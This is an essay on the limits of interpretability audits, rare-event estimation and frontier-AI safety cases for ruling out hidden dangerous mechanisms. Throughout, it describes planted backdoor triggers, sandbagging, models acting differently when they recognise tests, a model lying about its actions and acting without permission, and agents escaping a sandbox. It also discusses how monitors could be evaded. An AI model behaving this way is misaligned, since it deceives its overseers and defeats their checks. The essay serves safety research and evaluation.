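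The auditors also know more than they would in practice. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the agent never has to conclude that there isn't one, and the benchmark can't measure false alarms. In the sandbagging game, the blue team expected its suspects to be more capable than the small reference model, so it found Yew's poor performance suspicious, but Yew was the reference model with padding. Treutlein's auditor knew that he was looking for sabotage, a hint that an auditor who has to consider every possible danger wouldn't have.

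### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose that an auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. The calculation for an audit that reaches only part of a model applies here too, with one minus the detection rate as the chance that the audit misses the mechanism. What a clean result is worth then depends heavily on the detection rate:

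| Detection rate | Probability left after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 22% (AuditBench's hardest type of model, average over tools) | 3.9% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 58% (AuditBench's best tool, average over models) | 2.2% |
| 99% | 0.05% |

An audit that catches half of all dangerous mechanisms therefore only roughly halves the risk, while one that catches 99% reduces it about a hundredfold. The AuditBench rows are illustrative, because AuditBench's detection rates come from behaviours that are mostly much more common than a planted trigger.

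False alarms make a clean result weaker evidence that a model is safe, and they make a positive result harder to act on. Suppose 5% of the audited models are dangerous. If the audit flags safe models as often as dangerous ones, a model with a clean result still has a 5% chance of being dangerous. If it flags half of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones, only about 21% of the flagged models are dangerous.

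This calculation requires knowing the detection rate, which small tests leave very uncertain. Treutlein's auditor caught three saboteurs out of three, but an audit with a true detection rate of only 37% would catch all three 5% of the time. With a 37% detection rate, a clean result lowers the probability from 5% to 3.2%. By the same standard, the agent that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours could have a true detection rate as low as 39%.

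To show with 95% confidence that an audit catches at least 99% of mechanisms, researchers would have to plant about 300 and find every one. A perfect score on all 56 AuditBench models would show only that the audit catches at least about 95%, and less if four models with the same behaviour don't count as four separate tests. These bounds also assume that the planted mechanisms are a random sample of those the auditor is worried about. If the real mechanism is harder to find than any the researchers planted, even a perfect score on 300 would overstate the detection rate.

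## Can dangerous behaviour be ruled out without a complete list?

Auditors do not have a complete list of a large model's features, and they do not know how often they would detect mechanisms that nobody planted. But a complete list is only one way to support a claim about behaviour. Auditors could also prove a claim directly from the weights, estimate how often a behaviour would occur, or reduce the part of the model that needs explaining.

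### Proofs about a very small model

A model's weights determine its output on every input, so a proof about the weights can cover inputs that nobody has tried. The simplest proof is to run the model on every possible input, which is infeasible for a language model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding how a model works can shorten the proof.

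They trained 151 tiny transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each had one attention head, no MLPs and, judging by its dimensions, about 8,300 weights. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so they could also run the models on all of them. The average accuracy was 99.92%.

Each proof consists of a program $C$ that reads a model's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are:

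$$C(\mathcal{M}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{t}}\big[f(t_{\max}, \mathcal{M}(\mathbf{t}))\big]$$

Here $\mathbf{t}$ is an input, $t_{\max}$ is its largest number, and $f$ is 1 if the model $\mathcal{M}$ answers correctly and 0 otherwise. Running $C$ on a model gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy for that model. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of arithmetic that $C$ does. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as converting an explanation into a formal guarantee, which can then be used to test the explanation.

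The researchers reverse engineered the models and found that the attention head attends to each number about 3.4 times as strongly as to the next lower number, then copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. These findings gave them two kinds of shortcut.

One approach is to check fewer inputs. For this type of model, it is enough to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers. Take the input 5, 20, 60, 12. If the model is right on every sequence that ends in 12, contains 60, and has at most one other distinct number, either 5 or 20, then it must also be right on the original input.

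In the other shortcut, the program finds the most harmful effect the last number could ever have on the answer and assumes that effect in every case, instead of computing the actual effect each time. This takes much less arithmetic but makes the model look worse than it is.

| How the proof works | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
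| Check only sequences with at most three distinct numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about parts of the calculation | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate a minor part of the model, with a crude limit on the error | About 2 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof needs about four million times less arithmetic than the first, but it shows only that the model fails on at most 4.7% of inputs, which is about 790,000 inputs, when it actually fails on about 13,000. A hidden mechanism that made the model answer one particular input wrongly would lower its accuracy by 0.000006 percentage points, and of these proofs only the exhaustive one could rule it out.

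The guarantees weaken because the researchers must assume the worst about everything they can't explain, and these assumptions compound. For example, one matrix in the attention calculation is very close to a simple approximation. But when the team approximated the smaller matrices that produce it and assumed that their errors combined in the worst way, the limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. As a rough analogy, 100 errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10 but could reach 100. Using the typical figure in a proof would require showing why the signs don't line up.

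Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in real networks. They suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with heuristic guarantees about the typical case, which might scale better but would lose much of what an auditor wants from a proof.

The results support a link between understanding and proof. Among proofs of similar length, guarantees were tighter for models whose attention calculation was closer to the simple description. The method can therefore expose a false or vague explanation that someone reading feature labels might miss. But it also needs a precise definition of success. This is easy to give for finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody has written a formula for "never deliberately deceives its user".

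### Splitting up the weights

A sparse autoencoder can't learn a mechanism that is never active in its training text. The mechanism is still in the weights, so decomposing the weights instead of the activations is attractive. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) set out an early version of this approach, called parameter decomposition, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) set out a more scalable one. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied a third version to a complete, though small, language model.

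Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, which they call subcomponents, plus a remainder:

$$W^l = \sum_c \vec{U}^l_c\,(\vec{V}^l_c)^\top + \Delta^l$$

Each subcomponent reads one direction, $\vec{V}^l_c$, and writes to another, $\vec{U}^l_c$. Training keeps the remainder $\Delta^l$ small. Even if the decomposition is poor, the subcomponents and the remainder add up exactly to the original weights, so the sum includes every mechanism in these matrices.

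A second network then predicts how important each subcomponent is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. An importance of 0 means that researchers can weaken or remove the subcomponent, in any combination with other unimportant ones, without changing the model's output. Training pushes the importances down, so that as few subcomponents as possible account for each token, and penalises any change in the output.

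The words "in any combination" are necessary because two subcomponents may push the answer in opposite directions. Removing both would change nothing even though the model uses both, but removing only one would change the answer. Without this requirement, a decomposition could also have a separate component for every training text, built to give the right answer on that text. It would pass a test that removes all the other components at once, despite containing no information about how the model works.

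There are far too many combinations to test them all, so Bushnaq and colleagues combine random ones with an adversary that searches for the most damaging ones. In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, their method split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these were ever noticeably important, and an average token needed 205.

Many of the subcomponents made sense. Several responded to the first character of an emoticon, and the researchers rewrote one of them to make the model complete emoticons as surprised faces. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects, and the researchers admit they chose an easy case. Other subcomponents were obscure. While tracing how the model closes an angled bracket, the researchers found one that seemed to signal that some closing mark was due, but they could not work out which mark.

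The researchers measured how well the subcomponents reproduce the model as OpenAI did for GPT-4, by the amount of training compute needed to get an equally good model. All the subcomponents together, without the remainder, performed as well as a model trained with 82% of the original compute. Keeping only the subcomponents that the method marked as important on each token lowered this to 8–12%. The GPT-4 autoencoder scored 10% while replacing a single layer, so 8–12% for a whole model is respectable, although this model is much smaller than GPT-4 and may be easier to decompose.

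The adversary did much more damage when it had more time to search. The table shows how far the model's predictions moved when the adversary could weaken only subcomponents that were supposed to be unimportant (0 means no change).

| Steps the adversary could take | Change in the predictions (KL divergence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 |
| 80 | 3.8 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

By 160 steps the model's output is unrecognisable, so the claim that only these 205 parts matter is, strictly speaking, false for many inputs.

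Bushnaq and colleagues think that full resistance to the adversary may be too strict a requirement. When features overlap, unused parts of a network still interfere slightly, and an adversary can combine many of these small effects to change the answer. They suggest requiring resistance only to the combinations that researchers would realistically try, which should be enough for editing a model. An auditor, however, wants to combine explanations of individual inputs into an explanation of the whole model, and they say it is unclear how much resistance this requires, or whether their weaker requirement is enough.

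In the bracket example, 14 subcomponents were enough to predict the closing bracket under a lenient test, but they failed completely once the adversary could interfere. For a slightly shorter prompt, the explanation that allowed for an adversary had 162 subcomponents.

The method determines which subcomponents matter by running the model on ordinary text, so a mechanism activated only by a secret string would never count as important. Its weights would have to be in the remainder, among the 29,000 or so subcomponents that were almost never important, or mixed into one of the others. Nothing in the training would give it a subcomponent of its own. The auditor would know that the mechanism, if it exists, is somewhere in the sum of the subcomponents and the remainder, which a dictionary of features can't guarantee, but would not know where to look or what it does.

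### A proposal from physics

Both methods run into small leftover effects that might add up. Physicists face a similar problem when they describe a magnet without tracking every atom. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose using the physicists' solution, a set of techniques called renormalisation, in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*.

In the simplest version, a physicist groups neighbouring atoms into blocks, describes each block by a single number, works out how the blocks affect each other, and repeats this with larger blocks. At each step, some details affect the new description less and others affect it more. Details whose effect shrinks are called "irrelevant", and the physicist can drop them and still predict the behaviour of the whole magnet.

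Greenspan and colleagues hope to do something similar for neural networks. An interpretability tool would choose a level of detail, describe the model at that level, and provide a guarantee, or at least a diagnostic, that finer details can't change the result much. They call this property separation of scales. If it held, researchers would have a reason to believe that small errors stay small, which would address the problem that made the shortest compact proofs fail.

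It is a research agenda, and the researchers acknowledge its gaps. In a magnet, distance is the obvious scale for grouping things. A language model has several candidates, such as the length of a stretch of text or the size of a pattern in its activations, and nobody knows which one the model follows, or whether there is a single one. The researchers also don't claim that networks meet the strict conditions under which the physics applies.

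A planted trigger can be a tiny detail, such as ten particular tokens in a prompt of thousands, yet switch the model's entire behaviour. Physicists would call this detail relevant, because its effect grows at larger scales. A tool that sorted details by their effect on ordinary text would probably discard it.

### What a clean run of tests can guarantee

Instead of excluding a behaviour, an auditor could show that it is extremely rare. The basic tool is sampling. If a behaviour occurs on a share $p$ of inputs, then $n$ independent tests all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. This probability is below 5% once $pn$ exceeds $\ln 20$, or about 3. So after $n$ tests without a failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that

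$$p < \frac{3}{n}$$

The limit falls only in proportion to the number of tests, which is slow for a service with a billion requests a day.

| Tests, all clean | Highest rate still plausible | Failures per day it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 3 |

To be 95% confident that the model fails less than once a year, the auditor would need about 1.1 trillion tests with no failures. A person or program would also have to recognise the failure if it appeared, and the test inputs would have to resemble real inputs.

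Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked whether using more information about the model could improve on this. They studied transformers with one, two and four layers, and estimated the probability that a model's top choice for the next token would be one particular token, on inputs such as random Python code or strings of hexadecimal digits. They ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities and selected tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these events even once.

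Two of their methods use importance sampling, which makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are inputs that the researcher samples from a distribution favouring the rare output $t$, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the model produces $t$ on input $x_i$ and 0 otherwise. Input $x_i$ has probability $p(x_i)$ in ordinary use and $q(x_i)$ under the new distribution. Suppose the model produces $t$ exactly when the input contains a word that appears in one input in a million. If the researcher samples inputs so that half contain the word, half the samples produce $t$, but each counts for only two millionths, so the estimate is one in a million, the correct probability. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients, which indicate how changing a token would affect the output, to find inputs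 to favour.

This works only if the search finds inputs that produce the event, so it is at least as hard as finding a jailbreak. As an extreme case, Wu and Hilton consider a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody could find an input that produces a given output, but it is possible to estimate the probability of that output by treating the hash as random.

They therefore also tried activation extrapolation, which doesn't need to find a triggering input. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, splits each final activation vector into two uncorrelated parts, and assumes that the parts vary independently. As an invented example, suppose an output requires an unusual value in both parts, and each unusual value occurs on 1 input in 10,000. In 65,536 runs, each unusual value would appear about six or seven times, but the two would almost certainly never appear together. Pairing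 every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion combinations, about 43 of which contain both unusual values, so the estimated probability of the output is about 1 in 100 million.

Both approaches beat naive sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. But before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each one's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor would not have. They did this partly because some estimates were zero and their score could not handle zeros.

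*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same models with a score that allows estimates of zero. For the rarest events, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned zero. Extrapolation never returned zero, but it overestimated, and by more as the events became rarer. The likely reason is the independence assumption, since a few entries of a language model's activations take extreme values and uncorrelated quantities are not necessarily independent.

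They propose a method that estimates the event's probability in stages. It starts with a population of activation vectors, keeps those that come closest to producing the target token, generates new vectors near those, and repeats. The final estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each stage, so nine stages that each keep 1 in 10 would give one in a billion. When they penalised over- and underestimates about equally, this method beat the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with extrapolation on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, extrapolation did best because it tends to overestimate.

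The second scoring is closer to what an auditor needs, because an estimate of zero can lead to the release of a dangerous model, while one that is ten times too high leads to wasted work. The staged method was more accurate overall, but it badly underestimated some events, mostly on hexadecimal strings. It generates new vectors from a mathematical approximation of the model's activations, and that approximation was wrong in the extreme region that matters here.

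The events in these experiments are single tokens, on inputs whose tokens are independent of each other. Wu and Hilton point out that anyone worried about a single token could filter it out. Real dangers involve long outputs and actions. Their definition could in principle handle these, for example by having another model judge whether the output contains buggy code, but the estimate would then depend on the judge's accuracy. Parulekar and Liu mention 2026 work that estimates the chance of a harmful full reply to one fixed prompt by steering a copy of the model towards harm and correcting for the steering. They also mention a method that needs no samples, which so far applies to networks with random weights.

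For a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is in training, Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of catastrophe over a distribution that gives every possible input some chance. This would address the problem of untested inputs, but the probabilities could be extremely small. If the trigger were ten random tokens, a uniform distribution over ten-token strings would produce it with a probability of about $10^{-47}$. The method would have to distinguish that from zero, and researchers have tested these methods only down to $10^{-9}$. The definition of catastrophe would also have to be so strict that no model could meet it by accident.

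A correct estimate for ordinary users does not settle the matter either. An attacker who knows the trigger types it every time.

### Forecasting from smaller tests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) extrapolates from test queries that come close to producing bad behaviour. It uses each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to that query with a given bad behaviour. This chance is tiny for most queries and larger for a few. A language model assigns a probability to every token it might write, so a researcher can compute the chance of a specific reply without waiting for it to appear.

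They then use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with the largest value in a sample, to forecast how likely the worst query is to produce the behaviour when there are many more queries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the highest elicitation probability is 1 in a million among 1,000 queries, 1 in 100,000 among 10,000 queries, and 1 in 10,000 among 100,000 queries. If the pattern continues, the worst of 100 million queries will have a 1 in 10 chance of producing the behaviour. The developer can therefore estimate roughly when to expect the behaviour before anyone has seen it.

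This improves on the sampling bound, which doesn't account for how close the clean tests came to failing, but it assumes that the test queries are representative of later ones and that the trend continues. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries are representative for many kinds of risk, so that developers could use earlier traffic or a small trial release. They also suggest updating the forecast while the model is in use, which would reveal a change in the queries sooner.

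The method suits dangers that increase gradually, such as a model that becomes slightly more willing to describe a poison as the questions get cleverer. With a planted trigger, every ordinary query has an elicitation probability close to 0 and the triggering query has one close to 1, so there are no intermediate values to base a forecast on.

### Running only the part that people understand

Some interpretability researchers propose excluding deceptive mechanisms by running only the part of a model that they understand, instead of deciding whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of it is enough. If they understood 99.9% of the model, they could leave out the rest, and a deceptive mechanism in the missing 0.1% would have no effect. The reduced model might still be good enough to automate research, including further interpretability research, or to oversee other models as a trusted system.

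An auditor can't observe that a model lacks a dangerous mechanism, but a developer can cut the model down to what its ordinary work requires and easily check whether it still does its job. If the developer has cut something important for that work, the model's scores will drop.

Other researchers accept the logic but doubt that it can be carried out. One objected in 2025 that he knew of no explanation that accounted for more than 20–50% of the small piece of a model it was meant to explain. Other figures depend heavily on what one counts. Without the remainder, Bushnaq and colleagues' model performed about as well as one trained with 82% of the compute, but they have examined only a few of its behaviours, so most of what it ran on was not yet understood. The replacement model for the 18-layer language model agreed with the original on only half of the harder tokens.

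A second objection is that a reduced model may not be "understood" even if it consists entirely of labelled latents, because it may do things the labels don't suggest. Each latent also has a strength, and later layers can respond to small differences in strength that the labels don't describe. For example, a latent for "document for review" might be active at 3.1 in one situation and 3.2 in another, and the difference might carry a signal. The labels may also be slightly wrong. A stricter definition of understanding might remove this problem, but it would also make the 99.9% harder to reach.

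The last 99.9% would probably also contain a very long tail of small rules, each of which makes sense alone. Nobody knows what these rules might do in combination, and the three harmless features described earlier deleted a log entry when they acted together. One sceptic estimated a more than 0.1% chance that a superintelligent system could hide something in a model that people believed they understood. On that estimate, the risk from mistaken understanding would exceed the 0.1% that the proposal removes.

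The target also needs to specify what the percentage measures. The SAE that explains 99.96% of the variance at one layer of Qwen 2.5 7B would meet a 99.9% target, but a developer wouldn't know from that whether the model still worked. The loss in compute is a better measure for this purpose, and the most demanding one would be performance on the tasks the developer wants to use the model for.

### Models that are easier to cover

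Developers could train a model to be easier to understand from the start, instead of cutting down an ordinary one afterwards. Researchers at OpenAI tried this in 2025 by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. For simple tasks, they could then isolate small circuits and trace each connection. The sparser models were less capable, as Elhage and colleagues had expected of models without superposition. Making the models larger improved the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but the researchers found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

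A sparse model has far fewer possible interactions, which makes it easier to check for combinations that a list of features would miss. An auditor would still have to examine all of them, including those that no ordinary text uses, because a simple trigger needs only a chain of a few connections. The result would also prove nothing about a related ordinary model that a company deploys because it performs better.

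The easiest way to shrink the task would be to find that dangerous reasoning happens in one place. Work by Wes Gurnee and others in July 2026 concerns a small set of representations through which a model's deliberate reasoning may pass. The idea resembles global workspace theory in cognitive science. In that theory, many specialised processes run in parallel in the brain, and a limited shared workspace makes selected information available to all of them. If a language model had such a workspace, and planning to deceive someone required it, an auditor could monitor the workspace and ignore most of the rest of the model.

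This fits Olah's suggestion of restricting the worst-case claim to deliberate failures, and it would locate those failures in a specific part of the model. But a claim about every input requires that deliberate reasoning never bypass these representations. Researchers could remove the representations and check that the model can no longer plan, but that would be good evidence only for the plans they tested. A model under training pressure to keep suspicious content out of these representations might learn to plan elsewhere.

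The auditor would also have to interpret what appears on the stage correctly, so they would still depend on labels, though on far fewer of them. Some dangers would never appear there because they require no deliberation, such as a planted response to a fixed string or a model's habit of slanting every summary in the user's favour.

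## How much do safety arguments rely on interpretability in practice?

No method yet lets an auditor rule out a rare mechanism in a large model, but companies release new models every few months. They have to justify the releases on other grounds, and interpretability contributes much less to their arguments than enumerative safety would require.

### What a safety case claims

AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, uses "safety case" for a structured argument about safety in one setting, such as a given training run or deployment. This is already narrower than a claim about every input. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers narrow it further by deciding which parts of the world count as the system, specifying the conditions in which it will operate, and usually considering harm from intended use rather than from attackers. A lift maker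 can therefore argue that a lift is safe with eight passengers without showing that nothing could ever make it fall.

This approach fits language models badly, because their intended use includes reading almost any text. An AI agent browsing the web as its developer intended may come across a trigger string on a page that an attacker wrote. Long argues that it is unclear whether the engineers' methods work for advanced AI, because anyone who tries to apply them soon runs into unsolved scientific problems about how agents work.

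OpenAI makes a similar concession in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026. It wants structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. But it treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and expects it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

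### Amodei's goal for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He wanted something like a medical scan that developers could use to find a problem and, after further training to fix it, check whether the fix had worked. He thought such scans would probably be a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models. He estimated that the mature version was 5 to 10 years away and worried that this might be too slow, since extremely capable AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

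Dario Amodei argues for looking inside models because deception makes their outward behaviour unreliable evidence. He compared testing for deception to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He also hoped that developers who could see inside models might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. That would be a worst-case claim, but his goal for 2027, detecting most model problems, is much weaker. Suppose a model has 100 problems, of which 95 cause visible faults and 5 are hidden mechanisms with rare triggers. A tool that finds all of the first kind and none of the second still detects most of the problems.

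There is little public evidence that even the weaker goal is close to being met. In AuditBench, tools that read or edit activations helped the auditing agent a little on the easiest models, but not on those trained more strongly against confessing. Anthropic's staff, with better tools and more time, may outperform that agent. But the main conclusions of Anthropic's recent safety documents rest on evidence other than interpretability.

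### What clears a model for release

Developers publish a system card with a model to describe its tests and their results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes, in its overall assessment of severe risks, that the model does not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, argues similarly that Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties and is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk.

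This kind of comparison saves a lot of work, but the safety argument for the new model then depends on the assessment of the old one. If both models had learned the same hidden behaviour from similar training data, the auditors would find nothing new. The earlier assessment can also become less certain. In the September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported increased uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

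In these documents, interpretability is mainly a check on the behavioural tests. According to allthings.how, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in fewer than 1% of transcripts from Anthropic's standard behavioural audit. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so researchers suppressed Opus 4.7's internal representations of being evaluated. Its deceptive behaviour then rose more than in earlier models. Anthropic wrote that the finding needed further work, and the company had not fully resolved the issue before releasing the model.

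Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model deceives in 1% of ordinary tests and in 4% of tests where researchers suppress the representation it uses to recognise tests. If suppression makes the model act as it would with real users, the ordinary tests understate its rate of deception by a factor of four. The true rate could be lower if suppression disturbs something else, or higher if the model can recognise tests in some other way. The experiment needs only one representation and a measurable effect. Finding an effect gives Anthropic a reason to trust its behavioural tests less, but finding none can't show that the model is safe.

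Ordinary behavioural evidence can be enough to stop a release. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of poor results in alignment tests. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and that it sometimes acted without asking permission. Good results would have been weaker evidence that the model was safe. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed and that appeared during limited internal use of a long-running model. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to write new evaluations, and added monitoring. This worked because the failures were common enough to appear during limited use.

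### OpenAI's reliance on containment and monitoring

OpenAI's September guidelines for training rest on alignment training, containment and monitoring. They do not cover deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. To reduce misaligned behaviour, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating and set thresholds for stopping when models recognise that they are in a test. To contain it, they should attack their own sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what a model can reach) to find the gaps first. A live monitoring system should pause a run before it causes harm. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, adds that a member of another team must write a dissenting report on each safety case, and that any senior leader reviewing the case can veto the run.

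None of these measures requires a list of the model's features. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that because OpenAI cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, it relies heavily on security and sandboxing during training and keeps models off the live internet. When its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI also learned that sandboxing alone is not enough, and it now monitors models in most settings.

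OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, and began to widen it in August. This monitoring depends partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. The chain of thought shows a monitor some of the model's reasoning without any dictionary or labels, but only the part the model writes down. OpenAI's guidelines therefore recommend hiding the chain of thought from the automated graders that score a model in training, so that the model does not learn to write reasoning that looks good to them.

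OpenAI expects monitoring to get harder as models improve. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, propose limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and for the first one OpenAI suggests judging mainly how well people can monitor the models. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what they can understand. Human understanding would thus limit how capable a model may become, but monitoring a model requires much less understanding than fully explaining it.

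### Arguing from what a model cannot do

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro avoids having to prove that the model is aligned. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend, and argues that Gemini lacks the abilities to cause severe harm in this way. Let $H$ stand for severe harm from scheming, $S$ for stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and $A$ for basic situational awareness, meaning enough knowledge of its own circumstances to act on them. The argument is then

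$$H \Rightarrow (S \land A), \qquad \neg S \lor \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H$$

If severe harm requires both abilities, it is enough to show that the model lacks one of them. Evaluators then don't have to search the model's features for bad intentions, because a model that can't scheme successfully doesn't pose this danger, whatever its intentions.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) carried out a structured review of the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people spent about four person-months on the review, with limited contact with DeepMind. They found the case unusually clear compared with most public justifications and praised DeepMind for publishing it, but they challenged both premises.

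DeepMind supports the first premise by comparing the model with human employees, arguing that ordinary oversight has kept all but the extremely skilled from causing severe harm. The reviewers give two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Both incidents happened without stealth, through access to an important system and a failure of the usual controls.

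DeepMind did not define severe harm, so the reviewers used their own definition of at least $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths. The Knight Capital loss falls below that threshold, so CrowdStrike is the better example. A defender of DeepMind's case could also reply that both incidents were accidents, whereas a scheming model would have to cause harm on purpose and avoid discovery. But if careless changes can get past the controls, a deliberate change that looks careless might too.

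To support the second premise, DeepMind tested Gemini on tasks that require stealth or situational awareness, and Gemini did not do well enough to pass. The reviewers considered this moderate evidence that the model can't do those tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacks the abilities in deployment, where it may have different tools and more context. DeepMind also did not show that the model was trying its best, so it could have failed the tests by hiding its abilities.

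The reviewers therefore see a gap between the evidence, which covers behaviour on particular tasks, and the claim that the model has no dangerous abilities. They argue, from experience in other industries, that behavioural tests of a system whose workings nobody can inspect are not enough for such a high-stakes decision. Interpretability could help close this gap if it could reliably show that a model has no hidden abilities. So far, further training has been the better test, as it was for Cedar in the sandbagging game.

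An inability argument is also temporary. Situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a model more useful, so its developer is working to improve them. Once a model has both situational awareness and stealth, this safety case fails, and the developer needs another one based on the model's motives or the strength of its containment. The reviewers recommended that the case specify which observed behaviour would make it invalid.

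### Do the people who decide understand the argument?

Even a good safety case doesn't guarantee that the executive who approves a release has understood it. In a follow-up with a different team, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that this used to be a smaller problem, because writing a good safety case proved that somebody understood the system. Time pressure and AI-written documents have made a good safety case weaker evidence of understanding, since a language model can produce a coherent argument that nobody in the company has thought through.

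They propose two documents to make understanding visible. The first explains why the understanding behind a decision is adequate. It must show that the argument is consistent, rests on evidence, and either agrees with outside knowledge or explains why it differs. It must also list the argument's simplifications and show that each is true enough for the decision. In the second, the decision-maker claims that their own understanding is sufficient, supports this by showing that they can explain, predict and challenge the reasoning, and records what they do not grasp.

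This proposal requires a decision-maker to understand the decision, the system in its surroundings, and the safety argument, but not the model's weights. The list of simplifications would still expose weak uses of interpretability. For example, "the dictionary's latents are the model's features" is probably true enough when a developer wants to know why a model invented a paper. But to claim that the model has no sabotage mechanism, the decision-maker would have to explain why the 35% of variance that the dictionary misses doesn't matter.

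Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code, and on a book-length argument that advanced AI would kill everyone. They found that they could apply it in both cases, and that doing so led them to change the system and the safety argument. They designed tests of the decision-maker's understanding but did not try them on anyone, so it is unknown whether the tests can distinguish someone who understands from someone who has only read the summary.

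### How much to expect from looking inside

Amodei argues that a broad understanding of models is useful even when incomplete, because each advance makes it easier to diagnose problems. At the time, researchers had found only a small fraction of the billion or more concepts he thought a small model may contain. Broad understanding could also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, as Olah had hoped.

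Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in 2025 against his earlier view that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He accepts that a deceptive model can give its testers the answers they want. But he objects that people hold behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability, which has deep problems of its own, including superposition and the errors of its best tools. He doubts that either can provide high reliability, which he loosely defines as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He recommends combining interpretability with other safeguards, such as reading a model's chain of thought and asking many copies of the same model a question to see whether their answers agree. He is unsure how far his pessimism applies to the future, because large numbers of AI researchers might find better methods.

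One reply to Nanda is that his alternatives will work less well in practice than in experiments. Companies train commercial models much harder to appear friendly than researchers train their experimental ones, so a commercial model's text may be a worse guide to its reasoning than its activations are. Nanda agreed with this in principle. Future models may also reason in a form that people can't read, which would make it impossible to monitor their reasoning through the chain of thought.

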